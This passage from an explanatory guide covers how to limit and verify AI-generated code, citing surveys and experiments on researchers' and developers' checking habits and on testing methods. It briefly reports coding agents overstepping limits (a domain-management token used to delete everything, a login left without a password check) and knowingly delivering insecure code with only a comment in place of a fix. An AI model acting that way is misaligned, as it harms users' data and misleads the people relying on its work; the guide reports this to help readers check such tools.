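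The third step is to limit what the program may do. The survey script only needs to read the answers, so the researcher can make the data files read-only and give the script a separate folder for its results. Keys and tokens need similar limits. Crane writes that the token in the PocketOS case was meant for managing web domains, yet it could delete everything. A better token would have allowed only domain management and expired soon afterwards.

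A sandbox applies such limits to the whole program. Blocking the program's internet access is particularly useful for the survey data, because the script then can't upload the answers. However, giving the sandbox access to the entire home folder for convenience removes most of the protection.

Tools that use paid services also need a spending cap, and a tool for one person rarely needs a public web address. Each measure leaves some losses possible:

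| Measure | Loss it prevents | Loss that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Working on a copy | Damage to the originals during the trial | Leaks, bills and messages, and damage when the tool later runs on the originals |
| A tested backup | Permanent loss of files | Work done since the last backup, and anything leaked |
| Read-only or narrow access | Changes outside the permitted files or accounts | Leaks of anything the program can read |
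| A sandbox | Damage to anything outside it | Damage to files placed inside it, and leaks if it has internet access |
| A hard spending cap | Charges above the limit | Charges up to the limit, and charges on other accounts |
| No public address | Attacks by strangers who find the tool online | Malicious packages or files, and the tool's own mistakes |

### When a private tool becomes a shared one

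Suppose the owner of the photo tool puts it on a website so that relatives can add their pictures. The renaming code hasn't changed, but the tool now needs a login, stores other people's pictures and accepts file names from anyone who gets in. The relatives probably don't know that nobody has read the code. Missing logins and weak access controls, which hardly mattered on the laptop, are now the most serious flaws.

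Such flaws are hard to notice because the application works normally for an honest user. Deng and colleagues describe a live application whose login page accepted any password because the agent had left a note to add the password check later and nobody did. Of the confirmed flaws, 55.5% broke a security rule that the user's request had not mentioned, such as the need to check permissions on the server.

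Several kinds of change call for a fresh decision about whether the tool is safe enough:

- Another person starts using the tool or relying on its results.
- The tool becomes reachable from other devices, or its code becomes public.
- It receives a key to a real account, or permission to change files that it could previously only read.
- It begins to store information about other people.
- It can now spend money or send messages.
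- It starts running on a schedule, with nobody watching.
- An agent adds a package or a major feature, since code tends to get worse as agents extend it.

The wording of a request can reduce the risk of flaws before a tool goes online. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the confirmed flaws, reconstructed each project as it was before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature three times in each of eight setups. With a short, ordinary request, GPT-5.6 Terra reintroduced the flaw in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production reduced this to 11.0%, and installing a set of security instructions reduced it to 11.9%. Asking the agent to review its own changes barely helped (23.8%), and using the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol did not help (26.2%).

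A request with detailed technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions literally and used less of its own judgment. Users who don't fully understand a technical detail are therefore better off leaving it out. The agent's warnings are also worth taking seriously, because in about a fifth of the runs where a flaw returned, the agent had recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a comment or recommendation instead of a fix.

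No setup prevented all the flaws. Deng and colleagues advise asking for a specific check of unfinished tasks, logins, permissions, input handling and keys before publishing. Even after that check, they advise treating the application as a prototype that isn't ready for real users.

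## How do people decide that generated code is good enough?

Anyone who runs generated code has to decide when to stop checking it, usually without a fixed rule. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) studied how scientists make that decision by analysing 527 written accounts. In each account, a researcher described one recent programming task, how they used an AI tool for it, and how they decided the result was acceptable.

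The accounts date from July and August 2025. Almost all the researchers worked in the United States, about 40% were student research assistants, and half had programmed for six years or less. 62% mainly used ChatGPT, while only seven people named the coding agent Claude Code, so most of the researchers were probably copying code from a chat window and running it themselves.

### The checks that researchers reported

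Gabrielle O'Brien first read 106 of the accounts and drafted two lists of labels, one for tasks and one for checks. All three researchers then labelled another 50 accounts separately, in two rounds, and refined the definitions by discussing their disagreements. Their agreement reached 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. O'Brien labelled the rest alone, except for 16 unclear accounts that all three discussed. Of the 527 accounts, 21 were too vague to label, which left 506.

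The team recorded a check only if the account mentioned it. They took "I tested it" to mean running the code, because few scientists use automated tests. They counted automated tests only where an account clearly described them.

| Check | Share of the 506 accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output, other than plots | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
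| Used intuition or knowledge of the field | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain the code | 2.8% |
| Ran automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |
| Did the calculation by hand | 1.2% |
| Compared the output with another AI tool's | 0.4% |

About half the accounts (49.2%) mentioned only one check. Much of the code was probably not reviewed, since fewer than one in five accounts mentioned reading it. Independent checks, such as a comparison with a known result or a calculation by hand, were rare.

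These figures may be too low, because a person who wrote "I ran it" may also have looked carefully at the result. Some people may have exaggerated their diligence, since they were describing it themselves.

The checks varied with the task. Running the code was the only check researchers reported in 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, 26 of the 121 accounts of preparing data, and only 7 of the 59 accounts of mathematical or scientific computing. In debugging, they usually ran it to see whether the error message had gone. The survey script that replaces blank answers with zeros would pass that check.

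Some researchers were much more careful. One made two small data files with obvious answers and ran the code on them. Another opened the finished dataset and compared each value the code had filled in with the others in its column. At the other extreme, one person admitted reading less of a program as it grew longer and more complicated, and "just running the code and seeing what happens".

### Confidence and checking

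Each researcher also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing the task without AI, in the tool's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the tool's output. O'Brien and colleagues found no clear sign that people who checked more felt surer of their evaluations.

| Measure | Correlation with confidence in one's evaluation |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the tool | 0.33 |
| Confidence in doing the task alone | 0.30 |
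| Years of programming experience (on a logarithmic scale) | 0.17 |
| Number of different checks reported | 0.05 |

A correlation of 0 means that two measures show no tendency to rise together, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. Confidence in the tool and confidence in oneself were almost unrelated (0.02), so the pattern doesn't simply come from some people giving high ratings to everything. Together, those two ratings account for about a fifth of the differences in evaluation confidence. The kind of check made no clear difference. People who read the code gave an average rating of 4.27, compared with 4.09 for the others, but the researchers made several such comparisons, so a gap that small could be due to chance.

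One explanation is that short written accounts are too crude a measure of checking to reveal a real link. Another is that trust partly replaces checking, so people who believe in the tool feel sure of its output without examining it much. O'Brien and colleagues can't tell which is right, and both may be partly true. The wording of the question also matters, because people rated their ability to evaluate the tool's output in their normal work, not how sure they were that this particular program was correct. A statistician who usually recognises a bad result could reasonably give a high rating after a quick look.

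Nobody tested the code in these accounts, so the confident researchers may have been right. But the result is a good reason not to treat someone's confidence as evidence of what they have checked. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that programming tools could show what people have checked, such as whether anyone has compared the output with a known value.

People with less than about four years of programming experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves, while those with more experience tended to trust themselves more. Yet beginners and experts reported about the same number of checks. An expert can learn more from the same check, and may notice an impossible value in a table that looks fine to a beginner.

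### Accepting more code and feeling more productive

The accounts came from a larger survey of 868 scientists who program. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) reports the other results. Students used AI tools for programming more often than any other group, and less experienced programmers used them slightly more than experienced ones. Computing researchers used them more often than researchers in any other field. Among the 609 people who named a main tool, 77.5% chose a general chatbot and 14.4% a tool made for programming.

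The people who may find it hardest to judge generated code were therefore somewhat more likely to use it. About a quarter of the respondents didn't regularly use AI tools for programming, and 40 of the 210 who explained why mentioned accuracy. The accounts leave out that quarter, so the remaining researchers probably look more trusting than scientists in general.

The survey measured perceived productivity by asking users how far they agreed with nine statements, including that they finish programming tasks faster with the tool. The average score was 3.9 out of 5. The number of lines of generated code a person typically accepted at once was the best predictor of a high score among the factors the researchers examined. People who accepted more than 100 lines gave the highest scores.

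The correlation was 0.31. Squaring it gives the share of the differences in scores that the number of lines accounts for:

0.31² ≈ 0.096, or 9.6%

Other factors must therefore account for about 90% of the differences. One of the nine statements was about producing more lines of code. That statement alone could have created the link, but the correlation was still 0.28 without it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientists may judge their productivity by how much code they generate rather than how much they validate. Other explanations fit the correlation equally well. People whose work suits the tool may accept longer blocks and actually save more time. Beginners may benefit most because they have the most room to improve. Some users also accept a long block as a skeleton and then rewrite much of it. The survey didn't measure speed or code quality, so it can't show that people who accept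 more lines work faster or make more mistakes.

People can also misjudge their own speed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of experienced open-source developers who believed that AI tools had sped them up, although they took 19% longer when using them. The study used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to current agents, but the developers' misjudgment is still relevant.

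### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid. A person may miss a problem because the aid didn't point it out, or follow the aid's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Suppose a researcher gives an agent three years of survey data, and the agent's analysis covers only two. The researcher might not notice the missing year because the agent's report didn't mention it. Or they might see that a table covers only two years and use it anyway because the agent called the analysis complete.

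O'Brien and colleagues summarise several experiments on people who make decisions with help from AI. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations can make people rely more on an AI's answer, whether or not the answer is right. In another experiment that year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues made people engage with a problem before they saw the AI's answer. This reduced over-reliance but took more effort. People also rely more on an AI when its output takes more effort to check.

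Buçinca's method is easy to adapt to the survey. Before opening the table, the researcher could write down the rough average they expect and how many people it should cover. If they look at the table first, they may too easily think of reasons why its numbers make sense.

Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. They also cite evidence that people watch automated systems less closely when they are busy with other tasks, as many people are when using coding agents.

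A long run of successes is weaker evidence than it feels. If one short script in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, a user still has a good chance of receiving five correct scripts in a row:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or 59%

Any silent errors would make the run of apparent successes even longer. Wu and colleagues cite a related point that Lisanne Bainbridge made about automation in 1983, that people get less practice at catching a system's failures when it fails less often.

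The surveys of scientists can't show how common automation bias is among them, because they didn't measure the tool's accuracy or the possible harm. Reliance is excessive only if it goes beyond what those two factors justify.

### When an informal check works well

A quick look can be a good check when the person knows what the result should look like. Two outside researchers caught the error in the retracted divorce study this way. O'Brien and colleagues compare experienced scientists to calibrated instruments because experts constantly make small comparisons between expected and actual results. They think training should teach beginners what these scientists look at after running a program and which diagnostic plots they make.

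In a survey of scientists, among those who made little use of formal practices such as testing and code review, the more experienced programmers felt that AI improved their productivity less. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues suggest that experience may lead such people to examine generated code more critically. The survey offers some indirect support for this explanation, but they proposed it after seeing the data.

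For some tasks, looking at the output is the appropriate check. If a researcher asks for blue bars in a chart and the bars are blue, automated tests would add little. One respondent called such figures "literally visually validated". But looking at the chart doesn't show whether the program dropped some rows before drawing it.

Light checking can also be enough when the stakes are low. A scientist who makes a rough plot to look for patterns will often return to the same data several times, with a chance to notice a mistake each time. The right amount of checking depends on the task and on how visible an error would be. O'Brien and colleagues therefore don't conclude that scientists check too little.

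Relying on expectations can fail because people look hardest at results that surprise them. When Ken Gu and colleagues observed 22 professional analysts checking AI-generated analyses, the analysts first looked at what the tool had done, then checked whether the data made sense once something seemed wrong. In the exercise survey, the script that counts blanks as zeros makes office workers seem less active than people at home. A researcher who expected office workers to exercise more would investigate, but one who expected them to exercise less would probably accept the table because the error matched their belief.

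### Professional developers and coding agents

The scientists gave these accounts before the much stronger agents of 2026 appeared. Their most common check was to run the program and see whether it produced an error. Agents now fix most crashes themselves, so a user learns little from a run without errors. O'Brien and colleagues expect scientists to spend less time devising checks and more time judging the ones that agents have made.

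The newer evidence mostly concerns professional developers. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 48.0% of 14,304 respondents trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and 16.3% trusted it only for low-risk work. Another 16.3% trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions, and 6.6% trusted it for important decisions too. Stack Overflow combines these groups to report a "huge increase" in trust, from 31% in 2025 to 87%, but the 87% includes people who trust AI only under strict conditions. The two figures also aren't comparable, because The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that the earlier survey asked about the accuracy of AI output.

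Developers also seem to use AI less when the stakes are higher. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

Two companies that sell code-checking tools have also published surveys, and both benefit if checking looks like a problem. In Sonar's 2026 survey of over 1,100 developers, 96% didn't fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verified it before adding it to a project. CodeRabbit sponsored a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% of them worked in organisations that rely on agents to review code the same agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as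 thoroughly as human-written ones.

Wu and colleagues ran an independent, more detailed survey in August and September 2026. They kept responses from 203 people who use coding agents and discarded 380 others, most of them because the respondents had finished suspiciously fast. To review an agent's code, 63% compared its output with the requirements, 56% inspected the exact changes, 38% used automated tests and 21% asked another developer. The rates for using tests and asking another person are much higher than the scientists' 3% and 2%. Part of the gap may exist because these respondents chose from a list, while the scientists had to think of their checks themselves.

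Of the respondents, 52% carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Half admitted that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the agents. Willison's decision to stop reading every line of routine code is therefore not unusual.

People who reviewed code carefully weren't necessarily as careful about agents' actions, such as running commands or opening private files. Of the careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. This can be sensible for familiar, harmless commands, but 21% often did it even when an agent asked to read passwords or other sensitive files.

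## Which checks find the most errors for the least effort?

On a small script, counting rows and trying a tiny case with a known answer usually find the most errors for the effort, because each takes a few minutes and can expose a silent error. Running the script takes even less effort, but an agent has normally done that already. The checks that take more effort are for errors these two would miss. This ranking is a judgment, since nobody seems to have compared all these checks on ordinary personal scripts. The table lists them roughly from least to most effort.

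| Check | What it needs | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the code | Typical input | Crashes, missing packages and files | Wrong results |
| Counts, ranges and sampled rows | A rough expectation and the original data | Lost or multiplied rows, impossible values | Rare errors that keep the totals plausible |
| A known answer | A small case worked out by hand | Wrong formulas, mishandled blanks | Situations that the case leaves out |
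| Rules for the output | Something true of every correct result | Violations, even when nobody knows the answer | Wrong results that obey the rule |
| Randomised testing | A rule and a way to generate inputs | Failures on inputs nobody thought of | Inputs that the generator never produces |
| A second implementation | Another program for the same job | Slips in one version | Mistakes in both versions |
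| Reading the lines that matter | Someone who can follow them | Undisclosed choices, dangerous commands | Subtle errors in reasonable-looking lines |
| Formal proof | An exact specification | Any departure from the specification | A wrong specification |

### Running the final version

Even after the agent has run its code, it is somewhat useful for the user to run the final file in a new session. This can show that the script needs a package or data file that existed only in the agent's sandbox, or that the agent introduced a fault after its last test. Running the script on a second input, such as last year's survey, may reveal that the agent wrote a file name or the number of respondents into the code. If two runs on the same data give different results, the script probably uses random numbers without a working seed.

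A clean run rules out little else. The script that counts blank answers as zeros runs perfectly every time.

### Counts, ranges and a sample of rows

For the survey, the useful numbers are the rows in each input file, the rows left after each filter or join, the number of people included in each average, and the lowest and highest value in each column. The agent can make the script print most of them. The researcher should get the input row counts by opening the files in a spreadsheet, so that they don't depend on the script.

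These numbers would reveal a missing year, a join that multiplies rows, or an average over eight people when only six answered. They can also reveal impossible values. Luu describes an agent's analysis in which one task used 514% of a resource, when the maximum was 100%. A range check would have missed the same mistake if it had produced 51.4%.

Counts also miss errors that leave the total unchanged, such as a photo in the wrong month. To look for these, the user can pick some rows at random and compare each with the original. If an error affects a share p of the rows, the chance that a sample of n rows includes at least one of them is:

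Chance of finding it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of rows affected | Chance of finding it in 30 rows | Rows needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |

Checking thirty rows is therefore enough to catch a common error, but thirty is far too few for a rare one. The formula assumes the user draws the rows at random from a much larger set and recognises the error whenever it appears. The first thirty rows of a file are not a random sample and may all come from one year or one camera.

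The user should sample rows from the input and trace each one to the output, because a sample of the finished table cannot include respondents the script dropped.

### A small case with a known answer

Suppose four invented people answer the exercise question with 2, 4, a blank and 9, where 9 means "refused to answer". The researcher works out the average by hand before running the script:

Correct: (2 + 4) / 2 = 3.0

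Blank counted as zero: (2 + 4 + 0) / 3 = 2.0

Refusal counted as nine days: (2 + 4 + 9) / 3 = 5.0

Both mistakes: (2 + 4 + 0 + 9) / 4 = 3.75

Each mistake gives a different average, so a wrong result also helps identify which mistake caused it. However, some choices of numbers can hide errors. If the two real answers were 4 and 5, a script that made both mistakes would print 4.5, which is also the correct average.

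Working out the case forces the researcher to decide what a blank means, which the data file doesn't show. The agent shouldn't supply the expected answer, because it may repeat a misreading in its code. For the photo tool, the equivalent is a folder of a dozen files, including two pictures taken in the same second, a picture with no date, and a video.

The test case covers only the situations someone put into it. Testing with these four people would not reveal that a script counts a respondent twice when they appear in two files. Comparing the script's output with a published total or a figure from last year's report can test it on real data, although errors in opposite directions may cancel out in a single total.

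### Rules that every correct result obeys

Often the user doesn't know the answer but knows something that must be true of it. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that sorts a list. A test that only checks whether the output is in order would accept a program that drops some of the items. A better test also checks that the output contains exactly the same items as the input.

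The photo tool needs the same pair of rules, since folders can be tidy even when photos are missing. The first rule uses checksums, which are short codes that a program calculates from each file's contents. If the tool only renames and moves files, the list of checksums should be identical before and after it runs. A difference would reveal a lost, damaged or overwritten photo without anyone looking at the pictures. The second rule is that each photo's date must match its folder.

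A metamorphic test changes the input in a way whose effect is known and compares the two results. Shuffling the survey's rows, or copying every row once, shouldn't change any average. Adding one day to every valid answer should raise each average by exactly one. (The data for this test should contain no sevens, in case the script rejects an impossible eight.) In the earlier example, the four office workers answered 5, 3 and two blanks:

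| Change to the data | Average from a correct script | Average from the script that counts blanks as zeros |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Shuffle the rows | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Copy every row once | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Add one day to every answer | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The researcher compares each script's new result only with its earlier one, so the first two changes don't reveal the error. The third does, because the faulty script's average rises by 0.5 instead of 1. The researcher doesn't need to know that the right average is 4.0. However, a script that left out one of the three years would pass all these tests.

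Tests of this kind can find errors even in mature software. Naziri and colleagues had an agent write such tests for ten widely used programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC, and sent 180 bug reports to the programs' maintainers. Other people had independently reported 44 of the bugs. Of the remaining 136, maintainers had confirmed 65, rejected three, and had not yet responded to the rest. Most of the bugs produced wrong results, which a test that only checks for crashes would miss.

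The agent had an advantage there, because the rules behind 78% of the tests were in the programs' documentation. A personal script usually has no documentation, so its user has to supply the rules. An agent can suggest some, but rules it derives from the code are not an independent check, and very general rules are weak checks.

### Randomised testing

Once you have a rule, a computer can check it on thousands of generated inputs. This is called property-based testing. Programmers often call any randomised testing "fuzzing". Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based tests, tries 100 inputs by default and reduces any failing input to a small example. For the photo tool, an agent could write a generator that fills test folders with tiny files that have random dates, names and formats.

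A run of successes puts a limit on the failure rate. A program that fails on a share p of inputs passes n random trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the trials at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

| Trials without a failure | Limit from 3/n | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
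| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% |

After 20 clean trials, the tool could still fail on about one input in seven, though the true rate may be much lower.

The limit holds only if the trials are independent random draws from the inputs the tool will receive in use, and if the test detects every failure. Twenty holiday photos from the same phone are close to a single trial. The code must also stay the same, so the count restarts whenever the agent edits it.

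The formula doesn't apply to hand-picked tests because they break the first assumption, but they can still be more useful than random ones. If one photo in 10,000 has no date, a random sample of 1,000 photos has about a 10% chance of including one, while someone who thinks of the problem can test for it with one file. However, passing twenty hand-picked tests gives no estimate of how often the tool fails in ordinary use.

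Property-based tests and hand-written tests can catch many of the same faults. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) compared them on four software modules with 366 planted faults. Each property-based test caught between 6 and 33 times as many faults as each hand-written test, but together the property-based tests caught only three faults that the hand-written tests had missed. Those modules already had many hand-written tests. Most personal scripts have none, so property-based tests can catch more that would otherwise be missed.

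False alarms take up some of the time saved. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz and DeVoe, 2025) used an agent to test 100 popular Python packages. Of the bug reports that the researchers reviewed, 56% were valid. Among the 21 highest-scoring reports, 86% were valid.

### A second implementation

Comparing the outputs of two programs written for the same job can reveal errors on any input, even when nobody knows the correct answer. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, and the input that produced the difference shows where to look. Writing a second version used to take as much work as writing the first, but an agent can now do it in minutes. However, both versions may contain the same mistake, which the comparison won't reveal.

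In a classic 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After the programs had each passed 200 random acceptance tests, the researchers ran them on a million random cases and compared their output with that of a trusted program.

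The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. A program with that failure rate would pass 200 random tests about 14% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with only about 126 expected if programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of those cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a computer rounds its numbers.

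Knight and Leveson offered two explanations for why separate programmers make mistakes in the same places. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Compilers and ordinary tests may also catch the careless slips that differ between programmers, leaving mostly faults that come from common misconceptions. Knight and Leveson didn't think their specification was to blame, and they warned that they couldn't generalize from one problem to other programs.

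Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment using agents from several companies to write programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. In a million cases, there were 429 where at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

One mistake recurred across agents and languages. The program had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The two circles are the same for some triangles, so a few examples may not reveal the error.

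Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting unusually bad programs, one of which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Voting did little about the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

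Using another model helps more than asking the same one again. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 somewhat older models on 224 programming problems. A vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 27% when all three came from the same model. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference. Programs failed together more often on edge cases.

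Two studies suggest caution about relying on agreement between models, though neither tested code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so better models may not solve this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, below the best single model's 90.5%.

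A rough calculation shows what agreement is worth. Suppose each of two scripts has a 10% chance of being wrong, and half of those errors are shared. In 100 pairs, about 85 are right in both versions, 10 disagree because one version has its own error, and 5 agree on a wrong answer. If the scripts agree, the chance that they are wrong is therefore:

5 / (85 + 5) ≈ 5.6%

Agreement between the two versions nearly halves the risk, but much of it remains. The second version should start from the questionnaire and use a different method, such as a pivot table in a spreadsheet. If it starts from the first script or the same ambiguous request, the two are more likely to share an error. A related option is to have a separate agent write tests from the task description, which gave promising results on the engineering programs.

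### Reading the code or testing it heavily

Some experienced programmers, including Luu, doubt that people need to read code if they test it well enough. Luu bases this view on nearly a decade at Centaur, a company that designed processors. Its designers didn't review one another's code by default and wrote almost no tests by hand. About 1,000 machines generated and ran tests around the clock for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. When a test found a bug, the company kept that test permanently.

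Luu says Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year, while typical software companies that rely on review ship perhaps a thousand times as many per person. Luu has since tried randomised testing on many kinds of software that people said it wouldn't suit, and reports that it worked every time and usually found bugs faster, and with fewer false alarms, than asking a model to look for them.

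This is a strong example of reliable engineering without routine review, but it comes from one person's experience and doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out review. Centaur employed career test engineers and spent about 55% of its effort on testing. Luu thinks the specialists were probably the biggest difference from an ordinary software company. A processor also has detailed rules for what each instruction should do, whereas a researcher may never have written down how to treat a blank survey answer.

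Telling an agent to "write tests" doesn't get the same result either. Luu reports that people who care about testing consider the tests models write by default somewhere between worthless and marginally useful. Random testers written by models often find real bugs within minutes, but they miss basic cases that a person would include even in a hurry. These testers improve when someone explains to the model which inputs to vary and combine.

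A person reading the code can notice a step that nobody thought to test. A script might upload its data, delete files it treats as temporary, or return a default value when a calculation fails. Reading can also reveal a choice that the request left open, such as filling blanks with zeros. That choice is easy to question once someone sees it, even if every test has passed.

Readers miss errors too, especially when the code looks familiar. One fault in Knight and Leveson's experiment was a single wrong letter in a list of six coordinates, `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`. The acceptance tests didn't catch it, and it caused 1,297 failures in the million cases. A reader who skimmed the line might miss it too, but would find it by comparing the coordinates one by one.

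A person with little time can read just the important lines, which are those that load, filter, fill, recode or join data in the survey script, and those that move, overwrite or delete files in the photo tool. The agent can list and explain these lines, and the user can run a text search to check that the list is complete. In a pandas script, useful search terms include `fillna`, `dropna`, `merge` and `except`, which marks code that handles errors. Even someone who can't program can ask why each line is there.

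Stannard rarely reads the code of ShellSyntaxTree, a project described in *Software 2.0*, and instead spends the time on specifications, examples and counterexamples. ShellSyntaxTree analyses the structure of Bash and PowerShell commands. An AI assistant uses it to decide which commands need a person's approval, so mistakes matter.

Three things make this possible. The program has a narrow job and gives up with a warning when a command is too complex to analyse. Its tests compare its results for thousands of commands with the expected results in under a minute. Stannard also runs the assistant that depends on the program, so faults show up quickly and become new tests.

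Even so, Stannard thinks people should read most model-written code. Applications for end users have private data, passwords and connections to other systems, which are hard to verify without much effort. By these standards, the photo tool is a fairly good candidate for testing without reading, because its job is narrow and checksums can verify thousands of files. The survey script is a poor candidate because nobody has thousands of surveys with known answers, so the lines that define which respondents are counted and how are worth reading.

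### AI reviewers

Asking a second model to review the code takes little effort and catches some errors. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 proposed changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All the changes had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests.

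At medium effort, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 26 of the 55 wrong changes (47%) and rejected two of the 35 correct ones, at an average cost of about nine cents. It accepted 37 wrong changes at low effort and 25 at high effort. Every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes at every setting.

These figures may understate how good the reviewers are. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. The changes were also difficult cases, since they had already passed one set of tests. But if 10% of a set of scripts were wrong and the medium-effort rates applied, about 5% of the accepted scripts would still be wrong. Approval is therefore fairly weak evidence that a script is correct, though a specific objection is worth investigating.

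AI reviewers can also report problems that aren't there. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models systematically tend to overcorrect when they judge whether code meets its requirements. A user who can't evaluate an objection can ask the reviewer for an input that makes the program give a wrong result, then try it.

The best experimental evidence for research code comes from *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper, look for coding errors and propose further analyses. Some teams used no AI, some used ChatGPT as they wished, and some had to let ChatGPT lead without looking at the paper, code or data themselves.

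| Type of team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| People assisted by AI | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| Led by AI | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The unaided teams found more than twice as many major errors as the AI-assisted teams. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in minor errors could be. A major error was one that could affect the paper's claims, such as a wrongly defined variable. The AI-assisted teams may have read less of the code themselves, though the study doesn't establish the reason.

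The events took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window, and Brodeur and colleagues regard the AI-led result as a lower bound. Current agents can run the original code and fix errors without a person relaying messages, so they would probably reproduce far more. The result for assisted teams may be less outdated, because it also depends on what people stop checking when they have help. A researcher could first look for errors without help, then ask the agent.

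### Formal proof

A formal proof shows that a program meets a precise specification for every permitted input. Another program, called a proof checker, verifies each step. A valid proof rules out any failure that the specification covers, whereas random tests can only put an upper limit on how often the program fails.

For the photo tool, someone could prove that two different photos never receive the same name. The proof would cover photos taken in the same second, even if nobody had thought of that case. It wouldn't cover a full disk or a camera with the wrong date unless the specification described those too. For the survey, someone could prove that the script averages all the nonzero answers, but the average would still be wrong if zero was a real answer.

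The user therefore has to read and understand the specification, even if an agent writes both the program and the proof. For a small script, this can be harder than checking the code. Stannard suggests starting with something simpler, such as property-based testing. Proof makes the most sense for a small, exact component that many other programs rely on.

### An order of checks for the photo tool and the survey script

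For the photo tool, working on a copy of the folder:

1. Add two photos taken in the same second, one with no date and one video.
2. Record the number of files and their checksums, run the tool, and compare both lists.
3. Choose 30 photos at random from the original folder and check that each is now in the right month.
4. Run the tool again. Nothing should change.
5. Search the code for commands that delete or overwrite files, and ask about each one before running the tool on the originals.

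For the survey script:

1. Write down how many people the table should cover and roughly what the averages should be.
2. Run the script on the four invented people.
3. Run it on the real data, and compare the number of rows from each file and after each step.
4. Add one day to every valid answer in a copy of the data, and check that each average rises by one.
5. Read the lines that filter, fill, recode and join the data.
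6. If other people will rely on the result, recalculate the main figure from the original files by a different method.

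## How can an acceptable downside be worked out?

Testing the photo tool on a copied folder takes about fifteen minutes, while the full list of checks for the survey script could take most of a working day. Whether the checks are worth the time depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, and whether the user would notice it anyway. Most developers weigh these things informally. Rough numbers can sometimes decide whether a check is worthwhile, and they also show where informal judgment tends to go wrong.

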